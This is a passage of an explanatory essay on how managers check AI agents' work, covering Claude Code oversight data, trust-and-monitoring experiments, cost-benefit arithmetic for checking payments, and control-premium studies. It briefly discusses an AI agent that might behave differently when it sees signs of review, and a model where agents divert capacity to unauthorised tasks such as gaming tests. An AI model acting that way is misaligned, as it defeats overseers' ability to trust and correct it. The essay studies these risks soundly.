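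The figures are stronger evidence of a change in how users check than of how much they check. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes them as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That is also fair, since a rise from 5% to 9% is nearly a doubling but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. The logs record clicks and keystrokes but not attention, so a user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong looks the same as one who has left the desk. Approving each action at least puts it in front of someone, whereas interruptions on 9% of turns could come from close watching or from an occasional glance.

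People also interrupt an agent for reasons other than checking its work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Interrupting to change the requirements hardly implies doubt about the agent.

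Other factors may have contributed to the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people discovering a setting they would have liked from the start. People who found the agent untrustworthy presumably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group is mostly people it suited. Anthropic also reports both rates by users' level of experience, so the extra interruptions didn't necessarily occur in the sessions with automatic approval.

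A second set of figures, on Anthropic's own staff, may be compatible with the first, although it shows interventions falling over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The product improved over this period, and the figures count interventions per session rather than the share of turns interrupted. A user may well interrupt less often as the agent improves and still interrupt more than a beginner would.

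Practical limits, as well as trust, affect how much people supervise. Anthropic studied agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the automatic classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. To the extent that the number of steps explains the difference, these customers resemble the manager at the end of the quarter, who checks less because there is too much to check.

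The Claude Code figures come overwhelmingly from software engineering, and so do nearly half of the actions by customers' own agents. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because the user can run the code, see whether it works and compare it with the previous version before anyone else depends on it. In finance, law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic expects that the move from approving to watching could be slower there or take another form. An invoice agent is somewhere in between, because the manager can compare a payment with an order fairly quickly but can't recover the money by restoring an earlier version. The objection to the argument still applies outside software. Among the people for whom we have the best records, looser approval and more frequent intervention grew together, so neither alone is a good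 measure of trust.

### What checking does to trust

Checking can also change how much a manager trusts. Mayer and colleagues expect trust to grow through experience. When a manager takes a risk on an employee and it turns out well, she thinks better of the employee next time. But they argue that a strong control system hinders this, because she may attribute the good work to the controls rather than to the employee.

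Lloyd Strickland tested this in *Surveillance and Trust* (1958). He had people supervise two workers they couldn't see. Each supervisor could monitor one worker often and the other only rarely, and the two workers produced about the same amount of work. When the supervisors could later choose whom to monitor, they kept watching the worker they had watched more, and they trusted him less than the other, though he had given them no reason to. They knew the other worker did well when left alone, but thought this one might have done well only because someone was watching.

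Between people, checking can become a vicious circle. Mayer and colleagues cite Arie Kruglanski, who suggested in 1970 that closely watched employees may take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and cheat the supervisor when they get the chance. A supervisor who expects to be cheated has a reason to keep watching.

A manager of an AI agent can easily make the mistake that Strickland's supervisors made. She approves every payment for six months, nothing goes wrong, and she concludes that her approvals prevented disaster. Unlike Strickland's supervisors, she can test that conclusion by counting how often she had to change a payment, because the agent finishes preparing each one before she looks at it. If she approved 6,000 payments and corrected 12, the agent's own error rate was about 0.2%, plus whatever she missed. The count would be less informative for a human clerk, who may have been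 more careful knowing that she would look. The same is true of an agent that she steers while it works, as Claude Code's users do, because the finished work is then partly hers. She also has to record her corrections. If she doesn't, she will remember a lot of checking and no disasters, which is roughly the evidence Strickland's supervisors had.

Strickland's supervisors gave the worker too little credit for behaving well under surveillance, but people can also give too much. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports experiments with repeated trust games, in which one player gains by relying on another who is free to take advantage. Players behaved well when they knew in advance that the other side would monitor them, and exploited the other player when they knew that nobody would. The trusting players didn't expect this. They took good behaviour under monitoring as a sign of good character,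 and then trusted too much when they could no longer watch.

Whether this result applies to an AI agent depends on whether the agent behaves differently when it has signs that someone is checking. An ordinary matching program can't, because it has no information about the check. An agent built on a language model reads a lot of text as it works, and instructions that mention a manager will review each payment could conceivably affect what it does. The manager can guard against this with little effort by waiting until the agent has finished and then auditing a random selection of payments. The agent then can't know in advance which payments she will check, although it may still learn that audits take place.

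The best-known evidence that control can make people work worse comes from Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one participant played a worker and another an employer. The worker received some money and decided how much to give up, and the employer got two units for every unit given up. Before the worker decided, the employer could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, although a worker who cared only about money would have given exactly the minimum instead of nothing. Most of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

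Researchers who later repeated the study mostly found smaller losses, which didn't always cancel out the employer's gain from setting a minimum. The effect was stronger when participants' pay didn't depend on their choices, and it also appears in questionnaires about imaginary jobs, so people may resent control more when doing so costs them no money. Control in these experiments means a minimum that the employer sets in advance, which is closer to limiting what an AI agent may do than to reading its work afterwards.

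There is little reason to expect the effect in an invoice agent, because it depends on the worker having something to withhold and a reason to feel slighted. Correcting a matching system on invoice 612 doesn't make it put less effort into invoice 613. A model that learned from human writing might imitate an offended employee, but that would need testing on the specific model. The effect could still occur in the people who work with the agent. If a clerk reviews the agent's batch and the manager then reviews it again, the clerk may well see the second review as a comment on his own work and put less care into later reviews.

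A difference between clerks and software also complicates the test of comparing the agent with the best clerk. A manager knows that reading everything her clerk produces may offend him, so she holds back. She has no such reason to hold back with software, so she may check an agent more closely than an equally reliable clerk even if she trusts both equally.

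## When a check is worth its cost

A manager who doesn't fear an AI agent, and doesn't particularly want to decide everything herself, may still have good reason to check the batch of payments. Errors cost money and so does looking for them. To compare the two costs, she needs to know the error rate, the size of the possible loss and the cost of checking.

### Two payments

Suppose that checking a payment properly costs $40 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. The agent has prepared a $200,000 payment. It gets 1% of such payments wrong, and an error would lose the whole sum. Without a check, the firm loses an average of 1% of $200,000, or $2,000. The check prevents 80% of that loss, so it saves $1,600 and costs $40.

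The agent has also prepared a $50 payment of a kind it gets wrong 5% of the time, so the average loss without a check is $2.50. The check would save $2 on average and still cost $40.

The agent is five times as reliable on the large payment, and yet the large payment is the one to check. No error rate at all would justify checking the small one. If the agent got every $50 payment wrong, a check would save $40 on average, which is exactly what it costs. (A manager with an agent like that should stop using it, of course.)

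A check is worth its cost when that cost is less than the error rate times the possible loss times the share of errors the check catches. With the figures above, the error rate times the loss has to exceed $50. If the agent makes an error in one of every hundred payments, the manager should check payments above $5,000. If it makes an error in one of every five hundred, she should check those above $25,000. She can raise the limit as the agent improves, but large enough payments will always be worth checking.

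Reviewers often catch fewer errors than they expect to, but checking the $200,000 payment would break even if they caught only one error in fifty, so the assumed catch rate of 80% doesn't matter much. The assumption that the firm would lose the whole payment matters more. An honest supplier who is paid twice will usually send one payment back, and if the firm recovers 90% of the money, the check saves $160 instead of $1,600. Money sent to a fraudster's account is probably gone. Averages also understate what a check is worth to a small firm, because avoiding a 1% chance of losing $200,000 is worth more than $2,000 if the loss would bankrupt it.

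Factories have used similar arithmetic for decades. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), as manufacturing writer Michel Baudin explains on his blog (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective part through. If the share of defective parts is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is below, the factory should inspect none. Deming thought that inspecting a sample of each delivery wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. Baudin describes a common practice based on trust instead, in which factories accept deliveries from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect everything from the rest until they improve.

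That practice works fairly well when one bad bolt costs about as much as another. But payments can differ in size by a factor of thousands, so a manager who inspected according to trust would approve a $200,000 payment unchecked and examine a $50 one. Deming's objection to samples doesn't apply to her monthly audit of 50 invoices, however, because the audit is meant to estimate the error rate, which she needs in order to apply his rule.

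### A model of delegating and checking

So far the firm has both paid for the check and borne the loss, but in most offices these fall on different people. A clerk who runs the agent spends his own afternoon checking its output, while most of the money he might save goes to the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

In their model, a worker has a task and makes two choices. He chooses *d*, the probability that he hands the task to the AI, and *s*, the effort he puts into checking what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. If he finds an error, he discards the AI's output and does the task himself. The task can therefore succeed in three ways: he does it by hand and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and he notices and repairs it. Adding the three gives the success formula:

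*success* = (1 − *d*)*w* + *da* + *d*(1 − *a*)*φ*(*s*)*w*

Here *w* is the worker's own success rate, *a* is the AI's, and *φ*(*s*) is the share of the AI's errors that he catches with effort *s*. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.

The cost formula adds up the worker's effort in the same way. *C* is the cost of doing the task by hand and *v*(*s*) the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues also allow for the cost of running the AI, but set it to zero in their example, so it drops out here:

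*cost* = (1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*v*(*s*) + (1 − *a*)*φ*(*s*)*C*]

Checking takes time, and it is easy to overlook the additional time spent redoing the task when a check finds a problem.

The worker gains if the task succeeds and loses if it fails, and he picks the *d* and *s* that leave him best off after his costs. The firm he works for has its own gains and losses from the task and bears only a fraction of his costs. Huang and colleagues judge the worker's value to the firm by what the firm gets when he chooses what is best for himself.

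From these formulas they derive the surplus from checking, which is what a worker who has already delegated gains by making the effort to check:

*surplus* = (1 − *a*)(*Bw* − *C*)*φ*(*s*) − *v*(*s*)

*B* is how much more success is worth to the worker than failure. A check is useful only if the AI was wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*, and the worker notices, which has probability *φ*(*s*). He then makes a fresh attempt, which is worth *Bw* and costs him *C*. The reasoning is the same as for the $200,000 payment, except that the repair has a cost and may fail.

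### The example, step by step

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with figures in arbitrary units, chosen to make its effects visible. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs him 6, so *B* is 14. For the firm, success is worth 14 and failure costs 12, a difference of 26. The firm also bears 30% of the worker's costs. Working by hand costs 5 × (1 − efficiency), so *C* is 2.5 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5.

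If he does the task by hand, he gets 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2. The firm gets 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

If the worker delegates without checking, success becomes ten percentage points less likely. He loses 1.4 from that drop but saves 2.5 in effort, so he gains 1.1 overall. The firm loses 2.6 from the same drop and gains only 0.75 as its share of the saved effort, so it loses 1.85 overall. Skipping the check is therefore sensible for the worker, but it leaves the firm worse off than if it had never bought the AI.

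Suppose the manager checks the AI's work, at a cost equal to his effort, *s*. He catches a share *φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*) of the AI's errors, where *α* is his ability as a checker. With an ability of 1, the highest in the example, he catches two-thirds of the errors at full effort. The surplus from checking is 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × *φ*(*s*) − *s*, or 2.8*φ*(*s*) − *s*.

He should add effort until the benefit of a little more just equals the extra effort. For an ability of 1, that happens when 5.6/(1 + 2*s*)² = 1. So 1 + 2*s* is the square root of 5.6, about 2.37, and *s* is about 0.68. At that effort he catches 58% of the errors. With his checking, the task succeeds 80% of the time, more often than if he or the AI did it alone. His surplus from checking is 2.8 × 0.58 − 0.68, or about 0.93, on top of the 1.1 he gained by delegating.

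For the firm, the corresponding sum is 0.35 × (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5) × 0.577 − 0.3 × 0.683 ≈ 3.58. Subtracting the 1.85 the firm loses from unchecked delegation leaves a gain of about 1.7 over work done by hand.

| What the worker does (efficiency 0.5, checking ability 1) | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks with effort 0.68, his best choice | 4.03 | 8.48 |
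| Delegates and checks with full effort | 3.97 | 8.98 |

A checker whose ability is below a certain level stops checking altogether, rather than just checking less. The first bit of effort brings in 5.6 times his ability and costs 1, so it is worth making only if his ability is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Below that, he delegates and accepts whatever comes back, which is the right choice from his own point of view. A small difference in skill can therefore mean that one clerk checks and another never does, even though neither is lazy and both know exactly how often the AI fails.

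### The person who bears the loss wants more checking

For the same worker, the first bit of effort is worthwhile to the firm once his ability exceeds about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.18, the firm would like him to check, but he has no reason to.

Even a worker who does check stops too early. A worker with an ability of 0.3 does best for himself with an effort of about 0.49. He then catches 23% of the errors, and the firm ends up 0.5 worse off than if he had worked by hand. At full effort, he would catch 37.5% and the firm would be 0.3 better off. The extra effort would leave him only 0.1 worse off, but it determines whether the firm gains or loses by buying the AI.

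The firm has more at stake in each task than the worker does and pays for less of the effort. Dividing the firm's stake of 26 by the 0.3 share of the worker's effort that it pays for gives about 87, compared with 14 for the worker. As long as the firm's figure is larger, it will want at least as much checking as the worker does, whatever the error rate. But a clerk who expects to lose his job over one wrong payment may have more at stake than the firm, and will then check more than is good for the firm.

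The finance manager may want more checking than the clerk who runs the agent, but less than the firm's owners do. She represents the firm when she deals with the clerk, because any losses come out of her budget while the checking takes up his time. If he tells her that the agent is fine and another look would be a waste of time, he may be honestly describing what is worth his own time. She can agree with him about every fact, including the error rate, and still want the check. But she is the worker in relation to the owners, who might want her to read more than she does at the end of the quarter, when the checking takes up her own evening.

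Many decision-makers in the Vanson Bourne survey suspected their staff of using AI output without checking it. The model predicts this, but carelessness would have the same effect.

A firm can pay people to check. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort to their example. This raises the effort of the worker with an ability of 0.3 from 0.49 to about 0.75 and reduces the firm's loss from 0.5 to about 0.19, even after it has paid him. The reward doesn't solve the problem completely, and it works only if the firm can see the effort, which is hard to do from a usage log. The firm could instead pay him for correct results, which are easier to observe. In the model, this helps with some workers and backfires with others, since the bonus comes out of the firm's gain.

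Some experimental evidence suggests that such payments work, although it comes from the general public rather than the workplace. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), participants judged whether four image posts were credible. Some could earn a dollar per post for starting a reverse image search, which looks for earlier appearances of a picture. Others could earn a dollar per post for judging correctly, and some received only a badge. Incentives made people verify more and judge better. However, starting an image search with a right-click is much simpler than a clerk's job of checking a thousand invoices.

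The same gap can exist between a firm and everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling quickly but the cost of verifying it is not, because verification takes human time. They expect that deploying unverified systems will become "privately rational" for firms, since the firm keeps the gains and others bear part of the risk. For example, if the invoice agent underpays a small supplier, the supplier has to notice, complain and wait, and the firm has no reason to count that trouble when it decides how much to check.

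*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy and finds that spending more on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, although moving some money from AI capacity to verification can. In the model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised, such as gaming a test, and owners can pay for verification to discourage this. If all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the diversion returns. The result depends on agents that respond to prices in pursuit of a goal of their own, so it has little bearing on simple errors such as misreading a digit.

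### What the model takes for granted

The worker in the model knows the AI's success rate, but Huang and colleagues also consider workers who are mistaken about it. When the true rate is 65% and workers believe it is 70%, more of them delegate when they shouldn't, and those who check do so less. If they believe it is 60%, more of them work by hand, which avoids some losses but gives up some gains. For the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and an ability of 1, underestimating the AI helps the firm. He still delegates, but he raises his effort from 0.68 to about 0.76, and the firm's gain grows from 1.7 to 1.9. A manager might therefore not need to rush to correct a worker who slightly underestimates the AI.

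Nobody knows an agent's exact error rate, especially in the first months. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of payments still has about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 300 payments without one. So a manager who has seen 300 good payments can't yet rule out an error rate of 1%, and at that rate she should check every payment above $5,000. Early checks are worth more than the money they save, because they also show her how much to check later. She therefore has a reason to check a new agent closely even if she expects to find no mistakes.

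An average error rate can also combine two very different rates. Suppose that the agent gets ten invoices in a thousand wrong, that nine of the ten are among the hundred invoices in foreign currencies, and that each invoice is for $2,000. At the average error rate of 1%, a check saves $16 and isn't worth its $40 cost. But the error rate on the foreign invoices is 9%, so checking one saves $144, while checking any of the others saves less than $2. The manager should check only the foreign invoices, but she couldn't tell that from the average. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, they still find that AI makes some workers more valuable to the firm and others less valuable.

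The model also has the worker redo the whole task whenever he finds an error. This assumption fits a bad translation better than a wrong digit in a payment, which takes seconds to correct. Huang and colleagues test a version in which a repair takes 80% as much work as the full task, and the results hardly change. If repairs took no work, the best effort for the worker in the example would rise from 0.68 to about 0.86, and he would start checking at an ability of 0.14 instead of 0.18. So the assumption makes checking look somewhat less worthwhile than it is for invoices. Redoing the task does have one advantage, since a person who only patches the AI's version may keep an error he hasn't noticed.

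In the basic model, checking never does any harm because the worker never rejects a correct output, but real reviewers sometimes do. If the worker wrongly rejected one correct output in ten and had a 25% chance of getting it wrong when he redid it, his surplus from checking would fall from 0.93 to about 0.54. Checking would still be worthwhile, but if he rejected a quarter of the correct outputs, he would do better not to check.

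Huang and colleagues found such cases when they fitted the model to data on radiologists reading chest X-rays. In about 5% of cases, which they left out, the clinician appeared to overrule an AI that agreed with the experts. They then worked through one clinician's remaining 38 cases. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases (44.7%) when working alone and 15 (39.5%) when working with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%). The model implies that this clinician catches only 9% of the AI's errors and should work without it, but a difference of two cases separates working alone from working with the AI. The exercise is only a way of connecting the model to data, which is how Huang and colleagues present it. Their general result is more secure than any of the numbers, because it holds under nearly every change they make to the assumptions.

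They also find, less obviously, that a better AI can leave a firm worse off. Take a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 who can do the task by hand at a cost of only 1 and is very bad at checking. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without checking would lose him 1.4 and save him 1, so he works by hand. If the firm upgrades to an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, he would lose only 0.7, so he delegates. The task now succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the firm is worse off by 1. A manager who tightens her checks just after an upgrade may therefore have a good reason, even if she seems not to have noticed the improvement, because the upgrade may have changed what her staff do.

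### When checking takes longer

The time it takes to check AI work can determine whether delegating is worthwhile at all. *Management as AI superpower*, an early 2026 post on One Useful Thing by the business school professor Ethan Mollick, gives a simple estimate. It assumes that a task takes an expert seven hours, that the AI produces acceptable work 72% of the time, and that evaluating the work takes an hour. An expert who tries the AI once, and does the task without it if the result is bad, saves about three hours on average.

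The sum is easy to check. Avoiding a seven-hour task 72% of the time saves 5.04 hours, and the evaluation uses up one of them. That leaves about four. Mollick also counts the time it takes to write the instructions, without giving a figure, so his three hours imply about an hour for that. The saving shrinks by an hour for every hour added to the check:

| Time to check the result | Average saving at 72% success | Average saving at 39% success |
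|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 2 hours | 2.0 hours | −0.3 hours |
| 3 hours | 1.0 hour | −1.3 hours |
| 4 hours | 0.0 hours | −2.3 hours |

The longer times are realistic. Mollick took his figures from *GDPval*, in which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested AI on professional work in 44 occupations. They put the average task at 404 minutes and the average review at 109 minutes, not 60. With their figures, an AI that succeeds 72% of the time saves 182 minutes per task on average, or about two hours if writing the instructions takes an hour. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time, and they calculate that trying GPT-4o first would make an expert slower than working without it. The 39% in the table is their figure for GPT-5.

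Checking time matters even more on short tasks. Mollick's other example is a task that takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check. If the AI succeeds 72% of the time, it saves an average of 13 minutes, and writing the instructions could easily take that long. A manager who would rather do such a job herself may have worked out that delegating it saves little or no time.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the AI succeeds, which varies widely with the work. The best agent on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* completes about 75% of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, while the best model scores 12% on the much harder tasks in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Mollick's 72% includes ties with the human expert, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues count only outright wins when they estimate time savings. A tie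 is good enough for most purposes, and so are many losses. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. A manager who is content with acceptable work will redo less of it and save more time.

The expert could also ask the AI to try again before doing the task himself. If every attempt had the same 72% chance of success, he would spend an average of 151 minutes reviewing attempts until one succeeded, and the time saved would rise from 182 minutes to 253. But models fail consistently on some tasks, and on those he would review several failed attempts and then do the work anyway.

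Mollick's estimate also assumes that the expert recognises every bad result. If he catches only 80% of them, about one task in eighteen goes out with a bad result he believes is good. He doesn't redo those tasks, so his average saving rises from 3.0 to 3.4 hours. Anyone who measured only his time would conclude that he had become more productive. If he stopped checking, he would appear to save six hours.

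Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They found that about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If the same share applied to the 28% of tasks that fail in Mollick's example, about one task in 120 would end in catastrophe without a check. This is a guess, because Mollick used a later model. The average review costs $86. If it catches 80% of the catastrophes, preventing them is enough to cover its cost when a catastrophe costs more than about $13,000. A wrong diagnosis can cost far more than that, though insulting a customer will often cost less.

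## The wish to stay in control

If checking a $50 payment costs $40 and saves $2 on average, a manager who checks it loses an average of $38. She may have miscalculated or overestimated the chance of an error. Or she may know the figures and still want to decide for herself which payments leave the firm.

The wish for control is a separate motive from doubt about quality. Someone who has it keeps a decision even when she knows that handing it over would earn her more. A manager who doubts the agent should relax after a year of good results, but one who wants control may agree that the agent decides better than she does and still prefer to decide herself. Economists use the term "control premium" for the expected gain she gives up. It is hard to observe in an office, because both managers would probably describe themselves as careful. Economists have therefore measured it in laboratories,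 by finding out what people expect to earn from keeping a decision and from handing it over, and then letting them choose.

### The price of keeping a decision

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had students in Zurich play a game in pairs, with one as the principal and the other as the agent. The principal starts with the right to choose one of 36 cards, which determines what both players earn. One card lies face up and pays each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the principal 40 points, another pays the agent 40 points, and 33 pay nothing. The principal may hand the right to choose to the agent for that round before they search for information about the cards. Each player then picks a search effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of learning what every card pays. More effort costs more. The player without the right to choose can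 only recommend a card.

Whether she should do so depends on what she earns from the agent's favourite card. If it pays her 35 points, she loses little when he picks it, and he searches harder when he knows he will get his way. In one version of the game, the agent's favourite card pays her 35 points but her favourite pays him only 20. If both players try to earn as much as they can, she searches with an effort of 45 when she keeps the right, and he searches with 35. She can then expect

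10 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 0.35 × 25 − 25 × 0.45² ≈ 23.3 points.

The 30 and the 25 are what the two favourite cards pay her above the 10 points she can always have, and the last term is the cost of her search. If she gives the right away, the agent's effort rises to 55 and hers falls to 25, so she can expect

10 + 0.55 × 25 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 30 − 25 × 0.25² ≈ 25.6 points.

So she should delegate. Fehr and colleagues ran four versions of the game, and in two of them the principal does better by delegating. These are the average results:

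| Agent's favourite card pays the principal | Principal's favourite card pays the agent | Principal earned when she kept the right | Principal earned when she delegated | Share of rounds in which she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 19.1 | 24.9 | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 18.4 | 26.6 | 42.7% |

If the principals had cared only about their expected earnings, the last two figures would have been 100%. Random mistakes can't explain the gap, because principals would then have wrongly delegated about as often as they wrongly kept the right. They wrongly delegated in about 15% of rounds and wrongly kept the right in about 60%.

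Low expectations of the agents' effort don't explain why principals kept the right to decide, either. Fehr and colleagues asked the principals how much effort they expected from the agents. By those estimates, delegating would have paid better in 68% of the cases in which principals kept the right in one version of the experiment, and in 92% in the other. Practice helped somewhat. In a 50-round game with a higher reward for delegating, principals delegated in 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

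The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who has delegated may still find out which card is best for her and then see the agent choose a different one. She earns as much as she would if she had found out nothing and the agent had made the same choice. But principals who had just been through this were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had missed their best card without knowing which one it was. In a further experiment, Fehr and colleagues prevented principals who had delegated from searching, so that nobody could overrule them. Principals then delegated in 67.1% of rounds. They delegated in only 41.3% of rounds in a similar game where the agent could overrule them, even though delegating was more profitable in that game.

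Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret. A principal who is overruled knows she could have had her own card if she had kept the right to decide. The same feeling may explain why principals who did delegate often stopped searching altogether, in 37% to 54% of cases depending on the version, although a little effort cost almost nothing. If they didn't look, they would have nothing to regret. Suppose the agent pays for 98 boxes because the warehouse counted 98, but the manager would have paid for all 100 to keep a good supplier happy. If such decisions bother her, she might likewise avoid regret by approving every payment herself, or by handing the job over and never opening the log.

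A principal might also keep the right to decide because she dislikes the gamble that delegating involves. To control for this, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, first found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. They later had the same participants price the two resulting gambles with no decision attached. Someone who cares only about the gambles should price both the same. The large majority put a higher price on the gamble that came with delegating, which means they had required a more valuable gamble in return for giving up the decision.

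In Fehr's game, the agent also wanted a different card from the principal, whereas an invoice agent has no such preference. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed this conflict in *The Control Premium*. Their participants, mostly students, each took a quiz and had a partner who took a different one. Each participant previewed questions from both quizzes and estimated how likely she and her partner were to answer their own questions correctly. She then chose between two bets, one that paid $20 if she got a certain question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a certain question right on the other quiz. Both of her estimates were on the screen when she chose.

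If participants had always picked the bet they thought more likely to win, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices. They did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the 56.4% is already based on participants' own estimates of their chances. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

The premium also varied a great deal from person to person. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 draft, whose results differ somewhat from the published ones, the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner. Giving participants more information about the partner's ability hardly changed the premium. But people in a separate group, who chose without making or seeing any estimates, bet on themselves more often.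 Owens and colleagues suspect that people are embarrassed to pay for control when they can see the numbers, though overconfidence may also have had more influence without the estimates. If embarrassment is the reason, a manager may keep fewer decisions for herself once she sees the agent's error rate next to her own.

Betting on your own quiz answer differs somewhat from wanting the last word, though. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* argues that a preference for authorship, the wish for a result to come from one's own decision, can explain why people keep control in many of these experiments. A manager with this preference might get little satisfaction from approving a batch of invoices that an agent has matched, and would rather match them herself.

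### Supervised work looks better

Control can also change what a manager believes about quality. Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998), in *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, studied why managers don't give workers more say. Buell (1997) describes the experiment in an article for Stanford's business school. The researchers recruited 282 MBA students, supposedly to play managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but all of them played managers. The more involved and in control students felt, the better they rated the finished advertisement, although the work was identical. Students who felt more involved also thought more highly of the subordinate and of their own ability as managers.

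Pfeffer puts this down to a desire to think well of oneself. But people who had no part in the work made a similar mistake. They rated the advertisement more highly when they believed a supervisor had been more closely involved, a tendency Pfeffer and colleagues call "faith in supervision".

These biases make the wish for control harder to separate from doubt about quality. A manager who approves every payment may believe that her batches are better than the ones the agent handles alone, and if surveyed, she will give quality as her reason. The control premium would then be hidden in her estimate of the error rate. Owens and colleagues would not have detected such a premium in the quiz experiment, because they took participants' estimates as given.

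To find out whether her approval improves a batch, the manager can count her corrections, or have a colleague look for errors in two batches without knowing which one she approved.

The experiment involved human subordinates, and the bias may be weaker or stronger with software. The researchers reduced it by using the words "team leader" and "team member" instead of "supervisor" and "subordinate". It is unclear whether calling an invoice agent a team member would help. According to Buell, Pfeffer also suggested forcing managers to delegate by giving them many people to supervise. A manager with a thousand invoices a month is already close to that position, but she may respond by approving payments without reading the invoices.

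### Why a small adjustment can be enough

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but they are more willing to use one if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by letting participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that was imperfect but better than they were. Many preferred their own forecasts when they had to accept the algorithm's unchanged, but considerably more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This also improved their forecasts, because the algorithm's were usually still better than their own after a slight adjustment.

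This could show a wish for control or a wish for better results. The best evidence for a wish for control is that the size of the adjustment Dietvorst and colleagues allowed hardly mattered. Someone who thinks she can spot the algorithm's bad forecasts should want enough room to correct them properly, and moving each one by a few points would help her little. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the forecasts without caring much how large it was.

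However, people may also make small adjustments because they expect them to improve the forecast. Someone who thinks the algorithm is always slightly too pessimistic, for example, needs to change it by only a few points. An experimenter could separate this motive from the wish for control by asking participants how much each adjustment would improve the forecast, as Owens and colleagues did with quiz answers, and seeing whether they still wanted the adjustments they expected to be useless. Until someone does that, the result fits both motives, though participants' indifference to the size of the adjustment makes control the more likely explanation for at least part of it.

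In the invoice office, the manager might have a little control over the agent by setting the price difference it accepts, anywhere between 1% and 3%. She may expect a narrower limit to catch more overcharging, or she may simply be happier with an agent that uses a limit she chose.

Some evidence also comes from people working with an actual AI agent, although they were computer science students, not managers. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 of them do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. Students rated their trust in the agent here at 3.10 out of 5, the lowest of the five tasks, and their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65. Students regretted letting the agent act without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a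 success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret.

The students were content with the result, so poor quality can't explain their regret. Losing control could explain it, but so could the risk involved. A student may well look back on a sent email, even a good one, and think that it could have gone badly. If the agent had only drafted the email, the student would have both kept control and avoided that risk.

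### Letting AI speak to staff

The most direct evidence on managers comes from *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether leaders would let an AI assistant communicate with employees on their behalf. Its four studies included 2,507 people in the United States, 201 of them in a pretest. The researchers expected leaders to hold back because they want to control the conversation and to show employees that they care.

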